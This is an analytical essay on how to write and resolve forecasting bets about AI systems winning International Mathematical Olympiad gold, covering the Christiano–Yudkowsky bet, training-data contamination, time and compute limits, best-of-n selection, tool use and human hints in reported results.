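The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky had two different deadlines from the start. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI "built before the IMO" would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, but he disliked the Grand Challenge's open-source rule and restated his forecast as the "technical capability existing by end of 2025". Manifold's market quoted both men and would resolve yes if either acknowledged a success. Its creator told traders in the comments that the deadline was the end of 2025 unless Yudkowsky said otherwise.

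This mattered once OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, five months after the 2024 IMO and seven months before the 2025 one. The trader AdamK wanted somebody to run o3-mini on the 2024 paper immediately. Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that he thought only the actual 2025 exam could still produce a yes, even if the model got every 2024 question right.

AdamK pointed out that the original exchange covered any IMO from 2022 to 2025. He argued that the two men had apparently allowed attempts until the end of 2025, which only made sense if a new model could take an exam that was already public. In his view, the important question was whether the model had seen the problems, and OpenAI could confirm, directly or indirectly, that it hadn't. He saw no point in waiting another five months for a capability that already existed. He also said the Metaculus question on the IOI accepted this kind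 of result.

Neyman quoted the words "built before the IMO" and gave an example. Suppose o3 won gold on the 2024 paper, but no model built before the 2025 IMO won gold on the 2025 paper. He saw no reading under which the market should then resolve yes, because o3 did not exist in July 2024. Another trader defended the purpose of the clause. An AI trained after an exam could have the questions and answers in its data, the trader argued, so only an AI trained before the problems came out was certain not to have seen them.

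Christiano said in the same thread that he would judge by the 2025 IMO only, because his criterion had required the AI to be built before the exam, as in the Grand Challenge. He expected Yudkowsky to agree.

Neyman's argument about the wording was stronger. AdamK in effect proposed replacing the finishing date with a training cutoff, which only OpenAI could have confirmed. His strongest point was that a capable model would have had to wait until July for recognition. But a delay of a few months harms bettors much less than a wrong yes, which pays out money on a contaminated result. The model he wanted to test probably wouldn't have won anyway, given o3-mini's near-zero score on the USAMO 2025 proofs.

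The ruling still left the end of the year ambiguous. In his longer clarification, Christiano wrote that he would probably have raised his forecast from 8% to 10% if attempts on the 2025 paper had counted until December. He wouldn't love it if Yudkowsky claimed victory on such an attempt, but he wouldn't call it crazy either, because the two of them would have been predicting different events.

In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2021), Jason Rute suggested an idea that could have satisfied both traders. He asked whether the Grand Challenge might tell researchers not to look at the latest IMO problems until they had tested their model, and then retest the year's best models on the next IMO. Under this rule, a good score from o3 on the 2024 problems would have been provisional until July 2025. The first test relies on developers' honesty, but a developer who cheated would risk failing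 the second test publicly.

### Are past papers fair practice?

Even if a model has not seen a particular exam, it has usually seen most of the earlier ones in training. Some forecasters call this contamination and would be impressed only by an AI that had trained on no competition problems. Others answer that every serious contestant practises on old papers, so banning them from training would hold the AI to a stricter standard than the humans.

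Past exam papers don't count as contamination here unless they contain close copies of the new problems. Banning training on them would also be unworkable, because Olympiad problems are all over the web and in hundreds of books, and no developer could show that a large model had learned nothing from them. A question that required such proof could hardly ever resolve yes.

The comparison with human contestants also has a weakness, because it ignores how many problems each can study. The IMO has set only about 400 problems since 1959, and a dedicated contestant can work through nearly all of them. National olympiads have set far more. If 100 countries each set six problems a year for 40 years, that makes 24,000 problems. A model can train on all of them, while a student who spent an hour on each, eight hours a day without a day off, would need more than eight years.

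We can only guess how much this helps. One forecaster supposed that a person who had read every published olympiad problem would need little creativity to solve at least a couple of the problems on a new paper. Two problems are worth 14 points, and gold in 2025 required 35. Strong contestants reportedly also recognise a problem or two from similar ones they have seen, but may still need a lot of reasoning to solve them.

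A model's training data also extends well beyond olympiads. Epoch AI (2025) notes that problem authors sometimes take inspiration from research and may assume that no contestant has read the obscure article containing the trick, but a language model may well have read it. The third problem of USAMO 2025 was related to Gabriel graphs, a way of joining points in the plane that few school students would know. Several models recognised the connection but still didn't solve the problem. Epoch AI wouldn't call it cheating for a model to have read such an article, but it would credit the model with less mathematical skill if the article removed the need for a new idea.

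If the question is whether an AI can win gold, the model should be allowed to have seen past papers, since the exam measures what people can do after years of practice on them. Someone who takes the medal as a sign that AI can do original research has more reason to worry about this, but would learn more by reading the proofs than by restricting the training data.

### Luck in the choice of problems

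One fresh exam is a small sample. Suppose a system has a two in three chance of solving each of the six problems, independently of the others, and gets no partial credit. Its chance of solving at least five is

6 × (2/3)⁵ × (1/3) + (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.35.

Its chance of solving at least four, calculated the same way, is 68%. Epoch AI found that four full solutions were enough for gold in three of the ten years before 2025, and that the other seven required five. The same system's chance of gold would therefore be 68% or 35%, depending on how well a few hundred teenagers did that year. Even a system that solves nine problems in ten would fail to solve five about 11% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because real papers mix easy and hard problems.

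The score needed for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) can change by several points from one year to the next. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by Cline, a company that sells coding software, gives the 2026 boundary as 29 and DeepSeek V4 Flash's best score as 30. The boundary in 2025 was 35, so a score of 30 would have missed gold by five points.

A paper's difficulty for machines also matters, and the medal boundary doesn't adjust for it. Epoch AI's analysis of the 2025 paper uses ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rates how hard each problem is for humans, on a scale that goes up to at least 50. A typical IMO has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated the first five problems of 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other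 problems in that time were rated 50.

The Google DeepMind and OpenAI systems both solved the first five problems of the 2025 IMO and failed the sixth. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals revealed little about progress. Google's Deep Think had already solved a USAMO 2025 problem rated 30 for difficulty, and the company's AlphaProof system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't test whether the new systems matched AlphaProof's best result.

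There are two reasons not to dismiss the medals as luck. First, an easy paper raises the medal boundary for everyone. In 2025 it rose to 35, so a system that failed the sixth problem needed full marks on all the others. Epoch AI grants that this took reliability, since the systems had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. Second, Chen's ratings are a poor guide to what machines find hard. He rated the first problem the easiest, but none of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved it. Balunovic and colleagues, who run MathArena, found that the best of those models scored slightly under 40% on the whole exam, far below gold.

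Forecasters had worried from the beginning that an AI might do well because a year's problems happened to suit it. In the comments on Christiano's 2022 post, a former jury member of another international olympiad used the 2015 IMO as an example. Its five easiest problems were two in geometry that can be solved by long mechanical calculation, an easy one in combinatorics, an equation in whole numbers and an equation for an unknown function. He thought a program built for such types might score 35 without being anywhere near able to solve the sixth. According to him, the IMO's jury doesn't mind if a problem can be solved by brute calculation, as long as the calculation would take a good contestant more than a few hours, but a computer can still do it.

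Christiano agreed that 2015 would have been a good year for a machine. He later estimated that the types of problem he expected AI to manage would be enough for gold in 10% to 20% of years. His bet covered four contests, which he called "4 swings". If each paper has an independent 10% chance of suiting machines in this way, the chance of at least one such paper in four years is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34,

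or 34%. At 20% a year it is 59%. These are chances of a suitable paper, and someone would still have to build a system that could take advantage of it, which is partly why Christiano's forecast for gold was only 8%. A question that runs for many years gives a weak system many chances at a lucky paper, while a question about a single contest can fail a strong system because of one unlucky paper.

Organisers could also deliberately choose problems that are hard for machines. A Manifold trader listed this among his main uncertainties before the 2025 contest and suggested that the Jury might pick less geometry and more invented games. Epoch AI also considered this, but thought it would be hard to do against systems that nobody outside the companies had tried.

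### New problems kept secret

A private exam could reduce the role of luck by including more problems. For a system that solves two in three problems, the standard error of its score is about 19 percentage points on six problems and 6 on sixty. The organisers could also hold the exam whenever a candidate appeared, instead of waiting for the IMO in July. The AIMO Prize could use an exam like this, because its grand prize doesn't depend on the IMO itself.

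Somebody then has to decide what score on the private exam is equivalent to an IMO gold medal. Setting the boundary from human results requires people to sit the exam, and any of them can leak the problems. Bettors would have to accept a committee's judgement of the difficulty, and they couldn't examine the problems until the organisers published them.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain once testing starts. Organisers can run an open-weight model on their own computers, but to test a closed one they normally have to send the problems to the company. The company then has the questions, so the exam is fresh only for other developers. The bettors must also trust the organisers, and the dispute over OpenAI's access to FrontierMath showed how a funding arrangement can damage that trust. The IMO avoids most of these difficulties by keeping its problems secret until the exam and publishing them immediately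 afterwards.

Unsolved problems are another way to avoid contamination, because they have no known answers to leak. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open that August. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget. A solution would be strong evidence of original work, unless the curators had missed an existing solution in an old paper. But no human contestants have taken these problems as an exam, so a bettor can't use them to judge whether an AI has earned a gold medal.

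## Time limits, computing power and number of attempts

Even when a model can't have seen the exam, a question writer has to decide how much work the model may do. Questions about IMO gold often combine the human time limit with unlimited computing power, as the Grand Challenge did. Four and a half hours is a fairly definite amount of effort for a student, who can follow only one idea at a time, but not for a machine, because any number of copies can work in parallel.

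### What a clock limits

A language model writes its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A deadline therefore limits how long a single line of reasoning can be, but not how many lines can run in parallel. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, Axiom Math's record of how its Lean-based system did on the undergraduate contest, gives 110 minutes and 7 million tokens for the first problem, which is more than 1,000 tokens a second. AxiomProver is a group of AI agents that work on a proof together, and this rate presumably comes from running many of them at once.

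AxiomProver solved eight of the 12 Putnam problems by the end of the contest and the other four over the following days. Axiom Math marks those four with asterisks. Each problem is worth 10 points, so if every proof earned full marks, the system would score 80 out of 120 with the deadline and 120 without it. Few developers separate the two results so clearly. An adjudicator who has both can apply whichever rule the question specifies.

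An organiser can enforce a deadline by handing out the problems and collecting the answers, as the IMO did for companies in 2026. The time allowed can also be much longer than in a school exam. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

If a developer runs the test itself, outsiders can check only the dates. The date of OpenAI's 2025 announcement shows that the attempt took at most about four days, but nobody outside the company could confirm that it kept to the two exam sessions. In a summary of the conditions, which *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also quotes, Alexander Wei claimed "the same rules as human contestants" but didn't say how many copies of the model were running. The human rules don't cover this, because a student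 can't work as several copies.

### Four possible limits

A question can limit clock time, total computing power, money or the number of submissions. These limits differ in what they measure and who can check them.

| Limit | What it measures | What it leaves open | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time | How long the system takes to hand in an answer | How many machines work during that time | An organiser who hands out the problems and collects the answers |
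| Total compute | Chip-hours, or the number of calculations | How good the chips and the software are | The developer, or an organiser who runs the system on its own machines |
| Money | The bill at stated prices | Discounts, price changes and unpaid-for failures | Anyone who reruns a public model; only the developer for a private one |
| Submissions | How many answers reach the marker | How many attempts the system discards first | Whoever receives the answers |

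Total compute comes closest to what people mean by effort, but it is the hardest to check. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, as saying in 2025 that the organisation could not validate how much computing power the companies had used, or whether people had helped. A company could publish its chip-hours, but readers would have to trust the figure.

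A limit on submissions is the easiest to check, because the marker can count them. But on its own, it lets a system produce a million drafts in private and submit one.

### AlphaProof at the 2024 IMO

Google DeepMind's 2024 result shows how much a score can depend on the time allowed. Its main system, AlphaProof, searches for proofs in Lean, and a second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of gold. Google DeepMind (2024) announced this as silver-medal standard.

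*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof worked on the problems, which people had first translated into Lean. Four of the problems asked the contestant to find an answer and prove it correct. For each of these, a Gemini model produced 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

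AlphaProof then trained itself on each problem. A Gemini model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each one, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof attempted the variants alongside the original and learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. This method, called test-time reinforcement learning, produced proofs for problems 1, 2 and 6 after two to three days on each. Problem 6 was the hardest on the paper, and only five human contestants solved it. AlphaProof never solved the two combinatorics problems, 3 and 5.

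Google said in a statement quoted by Willison that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days for the others. Since AlphaProof's three problems took days, the quick one must have been AlphaGeometry 2's. If the systems had stopped after four and a half hours, they would have had one complete solution, worth 7 points.

They might have gone faster with more chips. Google measures AlphaProof's work in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of its AI chips running for a day. Hubert and colleagues tested four budgets on 258 past IMO problems, none of them in geometry:

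| Average compute per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest, and it raised the share of solved problems by 25 percentage points. Every tenfold increase in compute bought about 4 or 5 points. In principle, a company could fit the largest budget into one exam session by using

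500 × 24 / 4.5 ≈ 2,700 chips

for each problem. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof's main training as equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days, so 2,700 is not an absurd number for Google. The learning happens in rounds, however, and doubling the chips may not halve the time. It is hard to know whether AlphaProof missed the human time limit because the method was inherently slow or because Google DeepMind didn't give it enough chips.

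AlphaProof also complicates questions that have a freeze date. Google DeepMind stopped the main training and fixed the system's settings before the IMO released the problems. But the system then trained for days on variants of those problems, so a strict reading of "no later training" would disqualify it. That seems wrong because AlphaProof learned from its own attempts and not from anyone's solutions. Counting this training as test-time compute would be more sensible, but question writers have to specify that in the resolution criteria.

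### Best-of-n and pass@k

Best-of-n and pass@k are two ways to report results when a system makes many attempts. In best-of-n, the system produces n attempts and submits the one it ranks highest. In pass@k, a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if the system cannot identify which one.

In Scientific American, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, compares best-of-n to letting several students work separately and then choose one solution to hand in. She expects that human contestants would also score higher under that rule. Pass@k is even more lenient, because it is like letting all the students hand in their work and giving the team the highest mark.

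Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all 32 attempts fail is 0.8³², or about 0.0008, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8³² ≈ 0.999.

The model's pass@32 is therefore 99.9%. But if it must submit one attempt chosen at random, its chance of being correct is still 20%. The other 31 attempts help only if something can tell a correct proof from a wrong one.

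Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and the system submits one of the accepted proofs at random. If 20 of 100 attempts are correct, the checker accepts 18 of them and 8 of the 80 wrong ones. The probability that the submitted proof is correct is then 18/26, or 69%. The next table gives this probability for checkers of different quality, and the chance of solving at least five of six problems, the requirement for gold in 2025.

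| How the system chooses from 32 attempts | Chance per problem | Chance of at least five out of six |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 0.2% |
| Checker accepts 90% of correct proofs, 30% of wrong ones | 43% | 6% |
| Checker accepts 90% of correct proofs, 10% of wrong ones | 69% | 40% |
| Checker accepts 90% of correct proofs, 1% of wrong ones | 96% | 98% |
| Checker never makes a mistake | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

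The model writes proofs equally well in every row. A company that improved only its checker could go from almost no chance of a gold medal to near certainty.

Lean comes close to the checker in the last row, as long as the formal statement is right. That made it practical for AlphaProof to make 500 guesses at an answer. Hubert and colleagues write that they tuned the guessing for pass@k with a large k, accepting many wrong answers to include the right one. A system that writes in English has no such checker and has to use a model to judge its drafts. That model may have the same weaknesses as the one that wrote the drafts, in which case it will accept the mistakes that the writing model tends to make.

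Assuming that attempts are independent also overestimates pass@32. A model might average 20% because it always solves one problem in five and never solves the others. Its pass@32 would then be 20%, the same as its pass@1. Real models fall between these extremes, so the average score alone isn't enough to calculate pass@32.

### Who picks the attempt

Christiano's rule for the bet with Yudkowsky required one final proof and ruled out picking the best of a hundred attempts. The rule clearly excludes an entry if an employee reads a hundred proofs and submits the best, because the employee's mathematical judgement is part of the entry. It is less clear whether the rule excludes an entry if the harness runs a hundred copies of the model and another copy chooses the best proof, since no person has helped and the system submits only one proof. A question writer who wants to allow this should say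 that the system may make any number of attempts but must choose between them without human help or any information from the markers.

In Cline's test of DeepSeek V4 Flash and other models on the 2026 IMO, the marker chose which attempt counted. Cline ran several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem. V4 Flash scored 7, 4, 3, 7, 7 and 2 on the six problems, so 9 of its 30 points were partial credit on problems it hadn't solved. Keeping the best score can raise partial marks a lot. If a model is equally likely to get 2 or 4 points on a problem, it averages 3, but its best score in five attempts will be 4 about 97% of the time. V4 Flash's best scores across attempts added up to a gold medal with only one point to spare. A contestant hands in only one set of answers, and a single run by V4 Flash may well have fallen short of gold.

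Programming contests can allow many submissions because a computer marks them. At the IOI, contestants may submit up to 50 programs for each problem. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which reported o3's gold on the 2024 problems, also describes an earlier system, o1-ioi. With 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600. With 10,000, it scored 362, just above the gold boundary.

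The same model scored about 150 points more when it was allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. That allowance would not help a human contestant, who would have to send a submission every 0.6 seconds to use it up on all six problems in the ten hours of the IOI.

OpenAI had also built a selector for o1-ioi, which generated thousands of programs and chose 50 to submit by running them on test cases, some written by the model itself. OpenAI estimated that choosing the 50 at random would have scored only 156 points, nearly 60 fewer than with the selector. The later o3 scored about 396 points with the normal limit of 50 submissions. If the question set no submission limit, o1-ioi could therefore count as having reached IOI gold, but under the human limit only o3 would.

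### Fixed machines and fixed budgets

An organiser who wants to limit total compute can run every entry on the same machine. The AIMO Prize does this in its progress contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. In the second contest, which ended in spring 2025, entrants submitted programs, and Kaggle ran each one without an internet connection on a machine with four Nvidia L4 chips. Each program had five hours for 50 problems, or about 24 chip-minutes per problem, and the best team solved 34. AlphaProof's largest budget was 720,000 chip-minutes per problem, 30,000 times as much, on faster chips.

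Entrants could still make many attempts at a problem, but each attempt used time they might need for another. The answers were whole numbers, so entrants could use a simple selection method called majority voting, in which the program solves the problem several times and submits the most common answer. This works if the wrong answers are scattered over many numbers. It doesn't work for proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely have the same wording.

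Kaggle can verify these limits exactly because it times the runs and supplies the chips. However, companies with closed models can't take part unless they hand the models over. A model too large for four L4 chips can't win, however good it is, so the contest tests what AI can do on cheap hardware. It is reasonable to bet on that, but the result doesn't settle whether any AI can win IMO gold.

A spending limit is more flexible, and it works for closed models that the public can pay to use. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, for example, gives AI systems a fixed budget for its 68 open problems. A budget limits the number of attempts without anyone having to define an attempt, as long as failed attempts count toward it.

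Companies that choose how they report costs often leave out failed attempts. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten mathematical problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The figure is a fair price per solution if OpenAI tried only those ten problems, but if it tried a hundred at the same cost, each solution cost closer to $20,000. The $2,000 figure was also hypothetical, since OpenAI calculated it from the token prices of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

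Cline's figure of 12 cents for a gold medal has the same weakness. It is the price of V4 Flash's best single run, while the score combines the best answers from several runs. Even ten runs would have cost little more than a dollar, so the omission hardly changes the conclusion that olympiad mathematics had become cheap. Claude Fable 5 cost about $17.20 on the same problems, enough for about 140 attempts by V4 Flash. A money limit therefore favours cheap models with a good way of choosing between attempts, whereas a limit of one attempt favours expensive models that are usually right the first time.

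### Deedy Das's test of the 2026 problems

In July 2026, Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave that year's IMO problems to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Straits Times carried his report that all four had scored 42 out of 42. Reposts of his results also gave running times for three of them: 2.5 hours for Claude Fable 5, 3.8 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 17.4 hours for Moonshot's Kimi K3, including about 8.2 hours on problem 3.

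If those times are totals for all six problems, Fable 5 and Sol each finished both papers in less time than a contestant has for one. The first two perfect scores therefore clearly meet the human limit, however the models divided their time between problems.

Kimi K3 would not have earned a perfect score under the human time limit. A session lasts 270 minutes, and K3 took 491 minutes on problem 3, so it would have run out of time even if it had spent the whole first session on that problem. It would have lost up to 7 points there. Whether it would still have won gold depends on the question's rules for measuring time.

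Suppose first that K3 has to work on one problem at a time, like a student. It took 17.4 hours (about 1,044 minutes) in total. Even without problem 3, the other five took about 553 minutes, and the two sessions together last only 540. K3 could therefore have completed at most four problems, worth 28 points, which is one below the 2026 boundary. To reach the boundary, it would have needed a point of partial credit for unfinished work, and its harness would have had to submit that work when time ran out.

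If each problem instead gets its own copy of the model, three copies work in parallel in each session. Problem 3 still fails, but the other five count if none of them took more than 270 minutes. K3 would then score at least 35, comfortably enough for gold. A rule that specifies only "4.5 hours per session" permits both readings, so K3's medal could depend on which one the adjudicator prefers.

K3 would also have met the time limit on faster computers. It needed to run about twice as fast, and a provider can often speed up a model by using better chips or serving fewer customers on each one. Neither change makes the model better at mathematics. Under a strict time limit, a model can therefore fail because its server is slow, which is a poor reason for a bet to resolve no.

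The running times don't show how much computing was done, since a harness could have run one attempt or fifty during Fable 5's two and a half hours. The scores are also uncertain. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, says AI agents based on Claude marked the solutions, while another account says a Lean compiler checked them. In Cline's experiment, which used AI markers, Kimi K3's best answers to the same problems earned only 35 points, losing three on problem 2 and four on problem 6. Different harnesses, time allowances or markers could each explain the gap between Cline's result and Das's. Of Das's results, the perfect scores of Fable 5 and Sol are the more credible, because Cline's markers gave the two models 41 and 42.

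### Tao's argument and the reply

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist on the AIMO Prize's committee, responded to the 2025 gold claims in posts on Mastodon. According to Scientific American, his point was that what AI can do depends on how it is tested. He argued that people wrongly treat a capability as something an AI either has or lacks, when results can vary enormously with the resources it gets and how its makers report them.

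Tao asked readers to imagine changing the rules for a human team. The team leader could give the students several days for each problem, or put them in a time machine where months pass during the four and a half hours. All six students could work on one problem together and share their dead ends. The leader could submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none was good enough. The students would still have written every proof, but a team that wouldn't reach bronze under the normal rules might reach gold under some of these. He concluded that nobody should compare AI results with each other or with human scores unless someone other than the competitors had set the conditions.

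The time machine example is a reply to the common defence that a company kept to the human time limit. A thousand parallel copies can't all build on each other's latest idea, so running them isn't exactly the same as having a thousand times longer to think, but it is much closer to that than to one student working within the time limit.

The opposing view is that only solving the problem matters. A proof can be correct whether it took a minute or a month, and a mathematician who needs a theorem won't reject the proof because a data centre produced it. Before AlphaProof, nobody had built a machine that could prove problem 6 of the 2024 IMO in any amount of time. On this view, human exam conditions exist to make a contest between teenagers fair and practical, and needn't apply to a machine.

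This is a good argument against strict limits on time and compute if the question is what AI can do at all, but it doesn't justify every way of counting attempts. If a system produces 32 proofs and can't tell which one is right, a mathematician still has to find the correct one, which is much of the work. If a company publishes its system's successes and hides its failures, users can't know how often the system will succeed. Requiring the system to choose one submission per problem is therefore fair even to someone who cares only about solutions.

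The argument is also weaker when the question is about a medal. The gold boundary comes from the scores of students who had four and a half hours. With three days for each problem, many would have scored higher and the boundary would have risen. A system that takes three days to score 29 has therefore reached a gold boundary set by people who worked much faster.

In practice, the choice of limits has mostly shifted the date of a result by months. OpenAI reported o1-ioi's gold-level score with 10,000 submissions in September 2024, and o3's with the normal limit of 50 the following February. AlphaProof came within a point of IMO gold in July 2024 using days of computing, and a year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI both claimed gold within the time allowed for human contestants. A few months matter little to someone who wants to know where AI is heading, but they can decide a bet with a closing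 date. If AlphaProof had scored one more point, it would have met the terms of a 2024 bet on IMO gold only if the bet didn't impose the human time limit.

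## Tools, human help and cheating by the model itself

Limits on time and attempts mean little if the system can look up the answer or ask a mathematician. In its summary of its 2025 result, OpenAI ruled out tools and the internet, which is a good start, but it didn't mention stored solutions, other models or help from people.

The wordings in this table would hold an AI to roughly the same conditions as IMO contestants.

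| Help | Do IMO contestants have it? | Wording for a strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search | No | The system may not retrieve anything from the internet between receiving the problems and submitting its answers. |
| Code and calculators | No | The system may calculate only in its own written reasoning. |
| Proof checkers | No | No proof-checking program may give the system feedback before it submits. |
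| Stored solutions | Only what they remember | Nobody may show the system worked solutions during the exam, and it may not search a collection of them. |
| Other models | No, they work alone | Only one named model may work on the problems. Copies of it count as the same model. |
| People | Translated papers, and answers to written questions in the first half hour | After the company receives the problems, people may start the run but may not add instructions, choose between answers or edit them. |

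Few questions need all six rules. Someone who wants to know whether AI can do the work of a research mathematician might drop the first five, since mathematicians use search engines, computers and other people's papers every day. But dropping any rule changes what a success would show.

### Search, code and proof checkers

Once somebody has posted the solutions to an exam, a model with internet access can look them up instead of solving the problems. Internet access does much less harm with an open problem, where there is no solution to find. A ban on internet access can also exclude a model for reasons unrelated to its ability. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, wanted to try stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think and GPT-5 Pro, but the interfaces at the time didn't let users turn off web search.

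How much code helps depends on the exam. Each AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program that tries every case can sometimes find it without any mathematical insight. At the IMO, a program can reveal a pattern in small cases, but the contestant still has to prove that the pattern continues. Code also matters less to a language model than to a student, because the model can do long calculations in its written reasoning. On the geometry problem of the 2025 IMO, Gemini's first attempt with coordinates was correct apart from some small slips, which a later check caught. A ban on running code would make no sense at an AI olympiad, where the task is to write programs.

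A system with a proof checker such as Lean can check at once whether an attempt works, whereas students have to judge for themselves when a proof is finished. A system that uses Lean before submitting has shown that it can find a proof, but not that it can recognise one unaided. The Grand Challenge accepted this because it was a contest for formal provers. Anyone writing a question that allows both formal and natural-language entrants should state that this difference is acceptable, or an unhappy bettor may argue that Lean counts as a forbidden tool.

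### Google's collection of solutions

Google DeepMind disclosed more about its preparation for the 2025 IMO than whether the model used tools. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, write that the team trained the model on additional theorem-proving data, gave it access to a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, and added general hints and tips on approaching IMO problems to its instructions. Willison reports that the model used no tools and had no internet access.

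It isn't clear whether "access" to the solutions meant that the model learned from them before the exam or could consult them during it. Learning from them beforehand would be like studying past papers, which every contestant does. Consulting them during the exam would be more like using a book of worked examples, which the IMO doesn't allow in the room. Nothing suggests that the collection contained close copies of the 2025 problems, but an adjudicator applying a closed-book rule would still need to ask Google how the model used it. Google's announcement doesn't include a score for the same model without the solutions and tips, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 35 points depended on them.

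A question that asks only whether "an AI" can win gold should probably allow the collection, because a system with a built-in library is still an AI. The same reasoning applies to systems that combine several models. AlphaProof relied on Gemini to guess answers and write practice problems, and Huang and Yang suggest having Gemini, Grok and GPT-5 criticise one another's proofs. Combining models would be a problem only if the question were about a particular model or company, since nobody could say which model had earned the medal.

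### Translating problems into formal language

Human help can be harder to notice than the use of a search engine. Terence Tao imagined a team leader who rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, suggests promising approaches and steps in when a student spends too long on a bad one. AI companies and researchers have done some version of the first two at the IMO.

In 2024, experts translated the problems into formal languages for AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, and translated the proofs back. Human contestants also get translations, in up to three languages. But a translator working in Lean has more choices to make, and some of them help the solver. Problem 5 of 2024 involves a grid with 2,024 rows, 2,023 columns and 2,022 hidden monsters. In his formal solution, Joseph Myers replaced these numbers with N + 2, N + 1 and N. That is good style for a solution, but giving a machine the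 problem in this form would reveal that the particular numbers don't matter. Under his *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, problems posed as challenges keep the original numbers.

Myers also wants explanatory comments removed before the AI sees a formal statement, because a student given the paper in two languages gets no notes on how the versions correspond, and working that out is part of the exam. He objects to statements he has seen in some benchmarks that ask for only half of what the contestants had to prove. The translation for AlphaProof turned each problem's own definitions into assumptions of a single theorem. Myers would rather leave them as definitions and expect the AI to handle them.

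If a question allows formal entrants, it should require the shared, independent statements that Myers recommends. The organisers could have them ready on the day. Myers wrote formal statements of all the non-geometry problems on the 2024 shortlist before that year's contest, while he chaired the committee that selected problems. He warns that mistakes are very likely when nobody has tested a statement by writing a formal solution to it, so the rule also needs to say what happens if a statement is wrong. Giving no credit for that problem would be harsh on a system that correctly proved what it was given, but crediting a proof of a different and easier statement would be worse.

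Since 2025, the leading systems have read the official problems directly, so a question can avoid all this by requiring the official text.

### Hints to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Lin Yang, the UCLA professor whose unregistered attempt Epoch AI mentioned, set out with Yichen Huang to show that a public model could win gold at the 2025 IMO with a better harness. They had noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its allowance of 32,768 reasoning tokens before finishing a problem, so their harness spreads the work over several steps. Gemini writes a solution, then reviews and improves it with a fresh allowance. The harness next instructs Gemini to act as a strict marker and list every error and gap. Gemini checks that list for false alarms, revises the solution and marks it again. The harness accepts a solution only if it passes five separate checks.

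The system solved five of the six problems without search, code or other tools. Huang and Yang reported a score of about 85.7%, or 36 points. In MathArena's test of the same model, picking the best of 32 ordinary attempts gave a score of only 31.6%.

But the system also had some human help. Huang and Yang added a sentence after the text of problem 1 that suggested induction, a standard method for proving that something holds for every whole number. They added one after problem 2 that suggested analytic geometry, which works with coordinates. An adjudicator who rejected those two solutions would be left with three complete ones, worth 21 points, short of the 35 required for gold.

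The two researchers argued that the hints gave no essential help. They wrote that both methods are so common that a system with several agents would assign an agent to each, so the hints mainly saved computing power. They later backed this up by deleting the two sentences and running the same code again. Gemini still solved both problems but used more computing power. Grok-4 and GPT-5 also solved the first five problems in the same harness without hints.

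These results are convincing evidence that the model could solve the problems, but they don't settle whether the original attempt met exam conditions, because a person had read each problem and matched a method to it. If only one of ten standard methods works on a given problem, a system that has to try all ten does ten times as much work as one that starts with the right method. The extra work doesn't matter when time and compute are unlimited, but with four and a half hours for three problems, it could keep the system from winning a medal.

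Google's general tips are easier to defend. Advice such as "consider induction" is ordinary coaching if the model receives it with every problem, but it becomes a hint if someone attaches it only to the problem where induction works. A question writer can allow coaching and exclude hints by requiring the same instructions for every problem, fixed before anyone at the company sees the exam. The company could publish the instructions afterwards, along with proof that they hadn't changed.

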